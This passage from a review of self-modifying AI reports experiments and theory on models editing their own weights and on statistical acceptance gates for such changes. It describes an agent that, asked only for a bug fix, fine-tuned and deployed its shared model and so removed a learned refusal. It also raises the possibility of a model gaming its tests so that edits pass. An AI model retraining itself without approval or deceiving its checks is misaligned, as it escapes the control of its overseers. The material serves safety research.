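| 8 | Small change to the timing setting in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance, even after allowing for the choice of the best of eight, but the gain in session 1 could be. The check gave the same score, +2.5, to the best edit and to the one that did almost nothing. The standard error of that score was 1.2 points, and the check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer instead of the 16,384 in the final test. The check was enough to show that an edit was probably not harmful for these problems, but not to measure how good it was.

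The paper also emphasises that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions, but this depended on the order of the edits. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one without any comparison between the two, and the three submitted edits happened to come in ascending order of accuracy, which is one of six possible orders. In the reverse order, the same procedure would have replaced a model scoring 63.8% with one scoring 61.3%, and then with one scoring 57.8%. The improvements also did not build on one another, because each session started again from the original weights. An edited model has not yet run the next session on itself, which would be the first real test of repeated self-improvement.

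Like Astra's edit, the best edit mainly helped the model finish its answers, and the share that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The model's own explanation is that the edit makes certain layers forget earlier text faster, so the model gets stuck less while reasoning. If that is right, the edit might also make the model worse at remembering the beginning of a long document. The evaluation consisted of mathematics problems, so it could not detect that problem or any change in refusals.

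### Smaller models and a damaged copy

The researchers had given the same task to three smaller models from the same family in earlier sessions, without the reserved problems. The 2B model (two billion parameters) made no edit. Nine-tenths of its code failed, and its output described it as a text model without weights it could edit. The 4B model added random noise to its weights. The edited version solved nothing in any of its 17 tests, but the model kept adding changes until it had altered 240 tensors (separate matrices or lists of weights). It undid the changes only at the end.

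The 9B model also added noise, but it submitted the result, and its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not have shown a loss. The thermostat on a mild day lacked excitation too, but here the learner chose the uninformative data itself.

The researchers conclude that the ability emerges with scale. Their evidence is one complete session per model size, plus a second session for the 27B model with a shorter answer limit, which reduced the compute needed for testing. With the same limit as the smaller models, the 27B model found nothing worth keeping and tried to withdraw its edit, but the withdrawal didn't take effect. The model put the code for deleting the edit in its last message, which the software did not run in that session. The edit stayed on disk, but the researchers counted it as withdrawn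 based on the model's last message. A service that installed whatever was on disk would have deployed the edit.

The team also gave each model a damaged copy of itself, with eight rows of one matrix overwritten by strong noise. Only the 27B model found the fault. It compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one and got a ratio of 1,397 for the damaged matrix, against at most 162 elsewhere. It then capped the extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also raised accuracy on images from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the session had never used images. But the model had wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread, so it had also applied the cap to 19 healthy matrices. When the researchers later applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy's accuracy reached 55.0% instead of 33.0%.

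### An agent that retrained itself without instructions

In all these experiments, researchers asked for the edits, whereas Irregular asked only for a bug fix. It used two copies of one open-weights model, one to power a coding agent and the other to power an application that the agent maintained. The application was meant to translate plain requests, such as adding a column to a table, into a query language invented for the experiment, but at the start it got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and that it should make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training, weights or deployment.

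The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training tools and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it, and installed the new version. This replaced the model behind both the application and every future copy of the agent.

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to training tools and weights, and less often when there was a clear fix in the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Because Irregular gave the agents every necessary tool, the experiment shows that an ordinary request can lead to this result, but not how often it does in real companies.

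Irregular showed that a model updated in this way could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. It also showed that such an update removed a refusal the model had learned. In both cases, the side effects reached every service and agent that used the shared model. Training and deployment may each be normal engineering work that the agent is allowed to do, but nobody had separately approved the combination. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* anticipated this difficulty in its remark about joining open-loop systems. A frozen model can't change itself, and training software doesn't start by itself, but an agent with access to both forms a closed loop.

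### Which classical assumptions fail

**There is no fixed adaptation law.** The reactor's stability proof relied on the exact form of its adaptation law, and nobody can write down such a law for the 27B model. In eight sessions that started from the same weights and instructions, the model submitted a different edit in each of three and none in the other five. doubleAI's agent may change the update rule halfway through training. Ng and Kim's gate and the Simplex architecture don't require the learner's update rule, but they require a model of the plant, which here is a language model.

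Self-rewriting is easier to inspect than gradient training. The 27B model's edits are short programs that name the matrices they change, so a person can read and undo them, whereas a gradient step usually changes all the weights slightly and comes with no explanation. But the effects of a readable edit can still be hard to predict. Adding 0.5 to a setting in 48 layers is easy to understand, but nobody could have calculated beforehand that it would raise the score by 6.6 points.

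**Steps can be large.** Classical adaptation changes parameters continuously, or in steps small enough for the analysis to bound their effect. The edit in session 2 used *α* = 5. In the example with the output (2, 1), this turns a component of 2 into −8, reversing its direction and making it four times as strong. The number of changed weights doesn't indicate the size of the effect either, as Astra's edit of 0.016% of the weights shows.

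A larger change can do severe damage even when a moderate one has had little effect. To prepare the damaged copy, the researchers tried three strengths of noise on the same eight rows, which contain about 0.0005% of the model's weights. The undamaged model scored 69.8% on 24 easy problems. It scored 70.8% with noise 20 times the normal spread of the weights, 66.7% with 60 times, and zero with 200 times. Someone who had seen only the first two results would have expected a modest loss from the third. A monitor that looks for gradual decline would have had little to detect before the collapse.

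**The proposer can reason about the test.** The reactor's adaptation law responds only to the tracking error, whereas a language model can take into account that someone will examine the result. In its instructions, the researchers told the 27B model how they would judge its edit. They also ruled out some shortcuts they had anticipated, such as having the model make itself stop thinking early on every problem to avoid unfinished answers, which count as wrong.

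None of these experiments shows a model deliberately deceiving its test, and the 9B model's useless tests look like incompetence. But a stronger model could deliberately choose equally uninformative tests to get an edit accepted, or look for an edit that passes the known checks and changes something else. Even without deception, a model that tries many edits and submits the one with the best score creates a statistical problem, because that score is partly luck. Reserving problems that the model can't see, as the researchers did, helps with both, but it doesn't protect against changes that the reserved problems don't measure. In Irregular's experiment, a test consisting only of database queries would not have shown that the model had lost a refusal.

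## Acceptance tests for proposed self-changes

An operator can check a proposed change before it takes effect, even if nobody can analyze the process that proposed it. This check, called a gate, compares the candidate (the proposed version) with the incumbent (the version now running). It accepts the candidate only with a certificate, meaning a proof or statistical evidence that the candidate is better. The gate works with any proposer, whether a fixed rule, a language model or a person.

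### Rewriting only after a proof

The strictest acceptance test requires a mathematical proof that the change is beneficial. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher. It starts with axioms about its hardware, code, environment and utility, a measure of expected future success, and searches for a proof that switching to a new program now gives higher utility than not switching now. A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that switching now is also better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal in this sense, provided the axioms are consistent.

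Some of these proofs are easy. For example, a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof search is clearly worth the moment it takes to install. But the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove useful, and Gödel showed that any consistent axioms rich enough for arithmetic leave some true statements unprovable. The search can also be impractically slow. The initial searcher gives longer proof-writing programs less time, so a program of 100 binary instructions might receive only one part in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) of the total.

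*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the axioms can include probabilities, so randomness is not the obstacle. The difficulty is writing those axioms and finding the proof. For a language model, the axioms would have to describe what future users will ask, and the proof would have to derive from billions of weights how often each version of the model answers correctly.

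### Keeping whatever scores higher

Most self-improving agents go to the other extreme and keep any change that raises their score on a small set of test problems. Suppose a useless edit changes the outcome on ten of 40 problems, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The score then rises 38% of the time. An agent that makes hundreds of such comparisons will accept many useless edits and probably some harmful ones.

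*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this effect on small Qwen models while another model kept editing their instructions. When no large improvement was available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on fresh problems. The weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points. In a second experiment, the starting instructions included a deliberately harmful line that an edit could remove. The simple rule kept that improvement in most runs, but 30% to 42% of the edits it accepted were useless. A gate that ran a statistical test on each edit accepted only the real improvement.

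ZayxShawn's gate limits the risk of a wrong acceptance to 5% for each candidate, but the overall risk grows with the number of candidates. If the candidates are all useless and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance can exceed one half after 14 attempts.

### A budget for the whole sequence

The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the total risk instead. The operator sets an error budget *δ*, such as 5%, for the probability of ever accepting a change that is no better than the incumbent. Each attempt then follows five steps:

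1. The proposer suggests changes and may screen them on development data, as often as it likes.
2. The operator's software freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule, the sampling method and the statistical test.
3. It reserves a share *α*ₖ of the budget for this attempt, the *k*th, and records the reservation before anyone sees a result.
4. It runs both versions on the same freshly drawn test items. If the evidence reaches the required level, the candidate replaces the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
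5. It records the outcome and the budget used, even if the attempt failed or crashed, and the proposer continues from whichever version is now running.

The order of these steps matters. If the proposer could adjust the candidate after seeing the test results, the results would no longer be fresh evidence. If a crash returned the reserved share, a system could restart until a candidate passed by chance. The scheme also assumes that the system can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the budget records.

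Wu and colleagues prove that the budget holds for the whole sequence. Suppose that, whatever happened earlier, the test accepts a candidate that is no better with probability at most *α*ₖ. Then

P(any wrong acceptance) ≤ Σ P(attempt *k* is a wrong acceptance) ≤ Σ *α*ₖ ≤ *δ*.

The first step is the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. It doesn't require the attempts to be independent, so the proposer may learn from earlier results. One suitable choice for the share given to attempt *k* is *α*ₖ = *δ*/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] = 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), successive terms cancel and the shares add up to *δ* over infinitely many attempts.

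If the scoring rule and the test distribution never change, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* every accepted change is a real improvement, so the true average score never falls. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gate will accept anything, since a gate that rejects every candidate also satisfies it.

### A test that can stop early

An ordinary significance test requires the operator to fix the number of test items in advance. Checking the result after every item and stopping at the first good one makes a self-change more likely to pass by chance. The betting method that WATCH uses to detect changes in data avoids this problem, and it also works for acceptance tests.

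The gate starts with one unit of wealth and bets only on test items that exactly one of the two versions gets right. On each of these, it bets a fixed fraction of its wealth, say half, that the candidate is the version that got the item right. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the two versions are equally good, the bets are fair and, as with WATCH, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every item, accept the candidate as soon as it reaches 1/*α*, and stop testing at any time.

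The size of the bet affects how often the gate accepts a real improvement. If each bet is half the current wealth, a win and a loss together reduce the wealth by a quarter. The wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the items on which the versions differ, so a candidate that wins 60% will usually fail even though it is better. With smaller bets, the gate can detect weaker advantages but takes longer. Wu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among several bettors with different fractions and add up their winnings, which keeps the guarantee.

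### How much evidence a gate needs

Wu and colleagues also give a test with a fixed sample size, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each paired difference in score lies between −1 and 1. To accept a candidate whose true gain is *μ* with probability at least 1 − *β*, it is enough to have

*n* > (2/*μ*²)(√ln(1/*α*ₖ) + √ln(1/*β*))²

pairs. The table applies this formula to a gain of 0.02, or two percentage points of accuracy, with a 90% chance of acceptance and a total budget of 5%. Attempt 1,750 is about a year's work at Cursor's pace. The last column shows how many wins in a row the betting test with bets of one half would need.

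| Attempt | Risk allowed | Pairs needed (Hoeffding) | Straight wins needed (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 59,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 92,000 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 126,000 | 31 |
| 1,750 | 0.0000016% | 165,000 | 45 |

The number of pairs needed for each test rises slowly with the number of attempts, because it depends on the logarithm of the risk allowed per test. The size of the gain matters far more, since halving it quadruples the number of pairs. An operator who knows that there will be 1,750 attempts in a year can divide the allowed risk equally among them and use about 113,000 pairs for each, or nearly 200 million in total.

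Most real comparisons need fewer pairs than Hoeffding's inequality requires, because it allows for the worst possible variation, and two successive versions of a model usually agree on most items. If they disagree on 10% of items and the candidate is 0.02 better, an exact binomial test on the disagreements needs about 2,600 pairs at the first attempt and 5,300 at the tenth. The check on the 27B model's edits used only 256 problems. With that many pairs, the Hoeffding test accepts a first candidate only if its measured gain exceeds 17 percentage points, so it would have rejected all the edits, including the one that turned out to improve the score by 6.6 points.

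A gate with a fixed amount of evidence per attempt can also become unable to accept any change. Suppose it can compare only ten disagreements per attempt. The probability of winning all ten by luck is 1 in 1,024. From the seventh attempt onwards, the allowed risk is smaller than that, so even ten wins would not be enough. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the evidence from one attempt can favour improvement over no improvement by a factor of at most *C*, the expected total number of acceptances is at most *Cδ*, and the gate will almost surely stop accepting changes eventually. For 512 yes-or-no observations, *C* is 2⁵¹², so the bound is too large to predict when this will happen. Collecting more evidence at later attempts can avoid the limit. Resetting the risk budget would also avoid it, but would void the lifetime guarantee.

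### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a program that computes integrals by dividing the range of integration into intervals. Each proposed change raised or lowered the number of intervals, and the score was the share of 36 integrals that the program solved within a tolerance of 0.001. Because they could calculate every true score, they knew which acceptances were wrong. They ran each rule 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run. Screening used eight pairs, and the two statistical rules tested every candidate that passed screening.

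| Rule | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Final score | Pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate test of each candidate at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The gate prevented every wrong acceptance but used 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening. Separate tests without a shared budget did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score, so the gate more than tripled the number of evaluations for no benefit.

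The shared budget reduced wrong acceptances in a second set of simulations, which mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes. They occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for separate tests. However, almost all the errors it avoided were acceptances of changes with no effect, and separate tests hardly ever accepted a harmful one. When the larger of the available improvements was only 0.10, the strict budget achieved about a quarter of the total improvement that separate tests did. Part of this loss came from a poorly chosen bet. At the tenth attempt, the test detected a gain of 0.10 only 4.6% of the time, while the best possible test with the same 512 observations would have detected it 14.6% of the time. Separate tests may be the better choice for a system in which useless changes do little harm and improvements are valuable, although they carry no guarantee for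 the whole sequence.

The third experiment trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each round, three copies of the incumbent trained further with different step sizes, and the gate tested the best one on 25,000 random draws from a reserved pool. In the first round, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and the gate accepted the candidate. In the second round, the candidate scored 0.4 points higher than the incumbent on development data, but in the gate's test it alone was right on 401 draws and the incumbent alone on 405, so the gate rejected it. The two tests took about a minute in total, compared with four hours of training.

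One acceptance and one rejection show that the procedure runs, but they give little evidence about its error rate. A separate test at 5% would also have rejected the second candidate. Wu and colleagues don't count several earlier successes, on another image dataset and a simulated lunar lander, because the recorded evidence didn't support the acceptances.

### Bio-creep

Regulators of medical software faced this problem before language models began to edit themselves. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study a manufacturer that keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic program, some of which may be harmful. Because requiring an update to improve every measure is often too strict, they call an update acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens none by more than a small margin.

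Repeated approvals under such a rule can make a product much worse, even if every test is correct. Suppose a program detects 87% of strokes and correctly clears 89% of healthy patients, and the margin is two percentage points. One update raises the first figure by 0.1 points and lowers the second by 1.9, and the next does the reverse. After ten updates that alternate this way, the program detects only 78% of strokes and clears 80% of healthy patients, although each version passed when compared with the one before. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. In a series of drugs, each can be almost as good as the last, yet the final one hardly works.

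Comparing every update with the original version limits the total decline to one margin below the original, but a later update may then lose all the improvements made in between. Feng, Emerson and Simon designed two policies that compare candidates with previously approved versions and limit the number or the proportion of bad approvals over time. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies. The new policies controlled it and still approved most of the beneficial updates that the simple policies would have approved. The guarantee assumes that the patient population stays constant. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes this limitation and studies policies for populations that change.

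The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids bio-creep by requiring each change to strictly improve one overall score. It therefore rejects useful changes that leave the score the same, such as a version that runs at half the cost, unless the operator includes cost in the score.

Regulators have moved only part of the way towards automatic approval. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices based on machine learning by June 2026, but that manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation. Guidance from August 2025 lets a manufacturer specify in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them. The AEGIS software runs such a plan, comparing each retrained model with a fixed reference to guard against bio-creep. In a demonstration on predicting sepsis, it sent one candidate for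 clinical review because the share of cases detected had fallen from 72.3% to 70.2%. It approved the next candidate, which detected 69.7%, so its decisions depended on more than the distance from the reference.

### Gates for agents that edit their harness

Three frameworks from 2026 apply acceptance tests to agents that change their harness while the underlying model stays frozen.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds directly on the Statistical Gödel Machine. Its gate runs the old and new harness on the same tasks, computes a lower confidence bound on the gain, and subtracts a correction because a new harness changes which situations the agent encounters. It accepts the edit if the result is greater than the negative of a chosen tolerance, so a tolerance above zero would allow bio-creep again. Sengupta also found and corrected a flaw in an obvious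 way of dividing the budget over endless attempts, in which the shares add up to 1.69 times the budget.

The full system solved 34 of 52 software problems with GPT-5.5 and 28 with GLM 5.2, compared with 29 and 24 for the same scaffolding without its algorithms. Sengupta had switched the gate off for these runs, so the gains are not evidence for it. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, while a round without it took about seven. When the gate ran alone, it accepted no edits, and the unchanged agent solved 36 problems, more than the full system. Two runs of effectively the same agent thus scored 29 and 36, a bigger difference than the gain from the algorithms. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee holds when the agent generates its own proposals and its edits change the data used to judge them.

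Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, start from the fact that agents usually change themselves in response to failures. A repair may help with the failed tasks and harm others. If *Z* is the share of tasks that the agent now fails, *L* the repair's contribution to the overall score from those tasks, and *D* the average change, up or down, on the rest, then

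overall gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)*D*.

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and a repair raises its success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points, so *L* is 0.06. If *D* is at most 0.05, losses on the other tasks reduce the overall success rate by at most 0.035, so the overall gain is at least 0.025. A repair is accepted only if *L* is large enough, *D* is small enough, and the gain remains positive after allowing for measurement error. Cai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the guaranteed gains of all accepted repairs add up.

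This rule counts the whole permitted change on the other tasks as a loss. With a permitted change of 0.05, it can't accept any candidate once the agent succeeds on more than about 95% of its tasks, even with perfect measurements. A second rule uses the candidate's measured losses instead, so it can still accept improvements beyond that point. But the number of test runs that any reliable rule needs in the worst case grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement.

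In practice, the rule rejects many good repairs. In an experiment with coding tasks, three repair methods each produced 96 outputs, and between 26% and 39% of these appeared to meet the targets in a later audit. With 48 validation tasks per setting, the rule accepted two of the 288 outputs. Cai and colleagues then re-examined one rejected repair and found with 95% confidence that it raised the score on the audit tasks by at least 5.5 percentage points. The original test had measured its contribution at 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but the lower confidence bound was 0.038. Their guarantees concern average performance, and they note that protecting particular groups of tasks requires a separate estimate for each group.

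Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, test repairs during ordinary use. When an agent's scores stall or fall, the agent is notified and writes itself a new rule. An acceptance gate then replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions that had gone well on some measure. The gate keeps the rule if at least one failure improves by 0.05 and no measure falls by 0.05 in any replayed case. Where replay is impossible, the gate only checks whether the failure becomes rarer over the next three sessions.

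The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Of the 383 it rejected after a replay, 211 had fixed the original failure but broken something that used to work. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211. This is good evidence that repairs often have side effects. The gate must have missed others, because each replay included at most two protected cases.

The evidence that the gate improves agents is weaker. Average scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The study also did not compare the harness with an agent that kept all its rules without testing them. With GPT-5.6 Luna on one benchmark, the harness's lead of 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks became a deficit of 0.016 in the last, as the number of active rules, all of which had passed the gate, grew from 13 to 70.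 Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules crowded the model's context or contradicted one another. Small losses within the gate's permitted margin could also have contributed. A further check replays stored cases under all the active rules together, but it missed this decline, which consisted of small losses across tasks it had not stored. The harness cost 1.72 times as much to run and took 1.7 to seven times as long.

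### What a certificate covers

A statistical certificate applies to the average score of one specified object on one declared distribution of test items. The ImageNet certificate covers the accepted network's accuracy on a fixed pool of 49,968 images. It doesn't show that the same step size would help another network, or that the accepted network is better on other photographs. If the proposer keeps getting results from the same pool, later versions may improve only on those images, even though every certificate remains valid.

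An average can also obscure a rare, severe failure. Suppose a candidate answers two percentage points more questions correctly, but deletes the user's files once in 100,000 answers. A score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 1 for any answer, however serious the fault. The deletions therefore lower the average by at most 0.00001, and accepting the candidate is correct by the gate's standard. A test with 59,000 pairs has a 55% chance of showing no deletions. An operator can add a separate limit on deletions, but this requires anticipating the danger, and showing with 95% confidence that deletions occur less than once in 100,000 answers takes about 300,000 answers without one.

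The certificate also stops being valid when the agent's environment changes. Wu and colleagues warn that a new distribution requires a new argument, and that giving each period its own share of the budget doesn't solve the problem. The update itself may cause the change, for instance if a more capable agent attracts harder requests. Sengupta's correction accounts for this only if the operator knows how strongly the environment reacts to an edit, and no method estimates that with a guarantee while the agent is running.

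Keeping the released model is a safe default only while that model still works. AEGIS therefore monitors the released model separately from its decision about the new one, although its drift measure detects only changes in the inputs, not in how they relate to the outcome. In one simulated round, corrupted data ruined the new sepsis model, and the released model failed on the same data. AEGIS rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the released one. A gate that could only choose between the two would have had no acceptable option.

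## Proofs of what no acceptance test can guarantee

Gates often reject good changes, as Cai and colleagues' rule did. More test data would have reduced this loss, but no amount would have eliminated it. A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. A gate can be sound by rejecting every change or complete by accepting every change, but being both is difficult.

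### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate is both sound and complete for all programs. They treat an agent as a program and require only that the gate is itself a program and always returns a verdict. They use a simple score, which is 1 if the agent outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

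Suppose the incumbent outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate in the proof runs the gate on the proposal to replace the incumbent with the candidate itself. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better than the incumbent. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program can score higher than another.

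The result is closely related to Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem says that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no program can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of an agent staying within its refund limit, which nobody can decide in general. Given any program *M*, we can build an agent that first runs *M* and then pays out far too much. The agent stays within its limit exactly when *M* never halts, so a perfect checker of refund limits would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof, which has the same structure.

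For a fixed incumbent, "scores higher than the incumbent" is a property of this kind, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and they extend the result to search. A searcher only has to return one improvement from a list of proposals, if the list contains any, rather than judge every candidate. It may also read the code that generates the list. The searcher can still fail when the list consists of one special candidate followed by endless copies of the incumbent. The special candidate runs the searcher, outputs 0 if the searcher picks it, and outputs 1 otherwise, so the searcher either picks a candidate that isn't an improvement or misses the only one that is.

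Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most one third. It can use only finitely many sequences of coin flips on a given proposal, so an ordinary program could try them all and take the majority verdict. That program would be the perfect gate that the first theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to construct the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person.

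These premises fit language models only partly. A model with a limit on the length of its answers always finishes, so a gate could in principle test every prompt. The problem is therefore decidable, but with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and testing them all would take far too much computation. An agent that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to the premises, since those programs may run indefinitely. Even then, a developer loses little by rejecting a candidate that contains a copy of the gate.

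### A rising test score and a falling true score

Both guarantees hold again if the gate limits each candidate's running time and the number of proposals. It can then run every candidate for at most *T* steps and return the first one that beats the incumbent within that time. The special candidate no longer breaks the guarantees, because it would have to run the whole search, which takes more than *T* steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

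But the guarantees now apply only to the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score and lower the true one. For example, an agent might solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the test. Each update then speeds up one solution and breaks another.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Test score | True score |
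|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The proposer needs neither access to the gate nor any intent to deceive. The check on the 27B model's edits to itself had a similar gap, because its limit on answer length was much lower than the final test's. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a higher length limit, which would expose the loss in the table. Nobody knows how much drift could build up between these evaluations if the proposer adapted to their schedule.

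The construction proves that such drift is possible but doesn't show that it is common. *SpecBench* (2026) gives evidence on how often test scores mislead. Coding agents repeatedly optimised programs against public tests, while the researchers kept separate, more realistic tasks hidden. On one benchmark, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the public score without any gain on the hidden tasks, and on another 46.8% did. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

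True scores can also rise under an imperfect test. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents that rewrote their own code went from solving 12.7% of unseen mathematics problems to 45.1% by the fifteenth generation, though not steadily. Their training benchmark became harder as they improved. With a fixed benchmark of 76 tasks, the two highest-scoring agents solved 32.0% and 26.6% of the unseen problems. Changing the benchmark seems to have helped, but the comparison includes only one run of each kind.

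### Few mistakes, few improvements

Rice's theorem concerns perfect verdicts, but a developer might settle for a gate that makes few mistakes over its lifetime, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) proves that this can also involve major tradeoffs. The gate in this analysis is a classifier that uses some features of a proposed change, such as statistics of the new weights, to predict whether the change is safe. Scrivens assumes that any set of features that occurs among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones.

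Let *δ* be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts and *s* the share of safe changes that it accepts. Let *R* be the ratio of how common a set of features is among safe changes to how common it is among unsafe ones. Multiplying by *R* converts an average over unsafe changes into an average over safe ones, so

*s* = average over unsafe changes of (*R* × accepted),

where "accepted" is 1 or 0. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product. For any number *α* above 1,

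*s* ≤ (average of *R*^*α*)^(1/*α*) × *δ*^(1 − 1/*α*).

Suppose the features reduce to one number with a Gaussian distribution, and the average safe change lies one standard deviation above the average unsafe one. Scrivens calls this a separation of 1. With *α* = 3, the first factor is 2.72, so *s* ≤ 2.72*δ*^(2/3). A gate that accepts one in 1,000 unsafe changes (*δ* = 0.001) can therefore accept at most 2.7% of the safe ones.

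A gate can become stricter over time so that its *δ*s add up to a finite total. For example, the total is 1 if *δ* = 0.61/*n*² at step *n*. The bound on *s* then shrinks like 1/*n*^(4/3), and these bounds add up to about 7. The gate would therefore accept at most about seven proposals on average, even if every proposal were safe and however long the system ran. The average number accepted also stays finite whenever *δ* shrinks like 1/*n*^*p* with *p* > 1, provided the overlap meets a technical condition that Gaussian distributions satisfy.

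For a known number of steps, the gate works best if it divides the risk equally among them. With a million steps and a total risk of 1, it may accept one unsafe change in a million at each step. The threshold then lies 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change and 3.75 above the average safe one, so only about 87 in a million safe changes exceed it. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 in a million for a sound verifier, which accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. The 500,000 comes from assuming that the verifier can prove half of the safe changes safe.

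The first result does not apply to a schedule that tightens very slowly. If *δ* = 1/(*n* ln² *n*) from the second step on, the total risk is finite, but the bounds on *s* add up to infinity. Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier could then accept unlimited improvements at limited risk. The limit for a fixed number of steps still applies, and it grows slowly, from 18 acceptances in a thousand steps to 87 in a million.

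The main proofs also assume that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same. A proposer that learns to make unsafe changes look safe would reduce the separation between the two distributions. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions if the overlap never falls below a fixed level and the risk shrinks faster. According to Scrivens, the limit for a fixed number of steps doesn't need this assumption, but its formula uses a single value for the separation, so the limit holds only if no step has a larger separation.

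The separation affects the limit most. At a separation of 2, the limit for a million steps is about 2,900 acceptances instead of 87. At 5 it is 597,000, more than the assumed total for the verifier. A gate that tests each candidate's behaviour can increase the separation by running more tests, though only for faults that the tests can reveal. If the test results are independent, 25 times as many tests raise it from 1 to 5. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against judging changes from a fixed, weak signal, but a much weaker one against testing.

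In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) trained classifiers to recognise unsafe changes to a simulated robot's 240-parameter controller. The experiments used weak signals, and fifteen of the classifiers received only the weights or statistics of the weights. One network fitted its training examples perfectly but accepted 26% of new unsafe changes and 33% of safe ones. Scrivens reports that all 18 classifiers tested failed to combine limited risk with unlimited improvement. Any classifier with a fixed threshold and a constant error rate was certain to fail, because a constant risk per step adds up without limit.

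### Where the safety margin would come from

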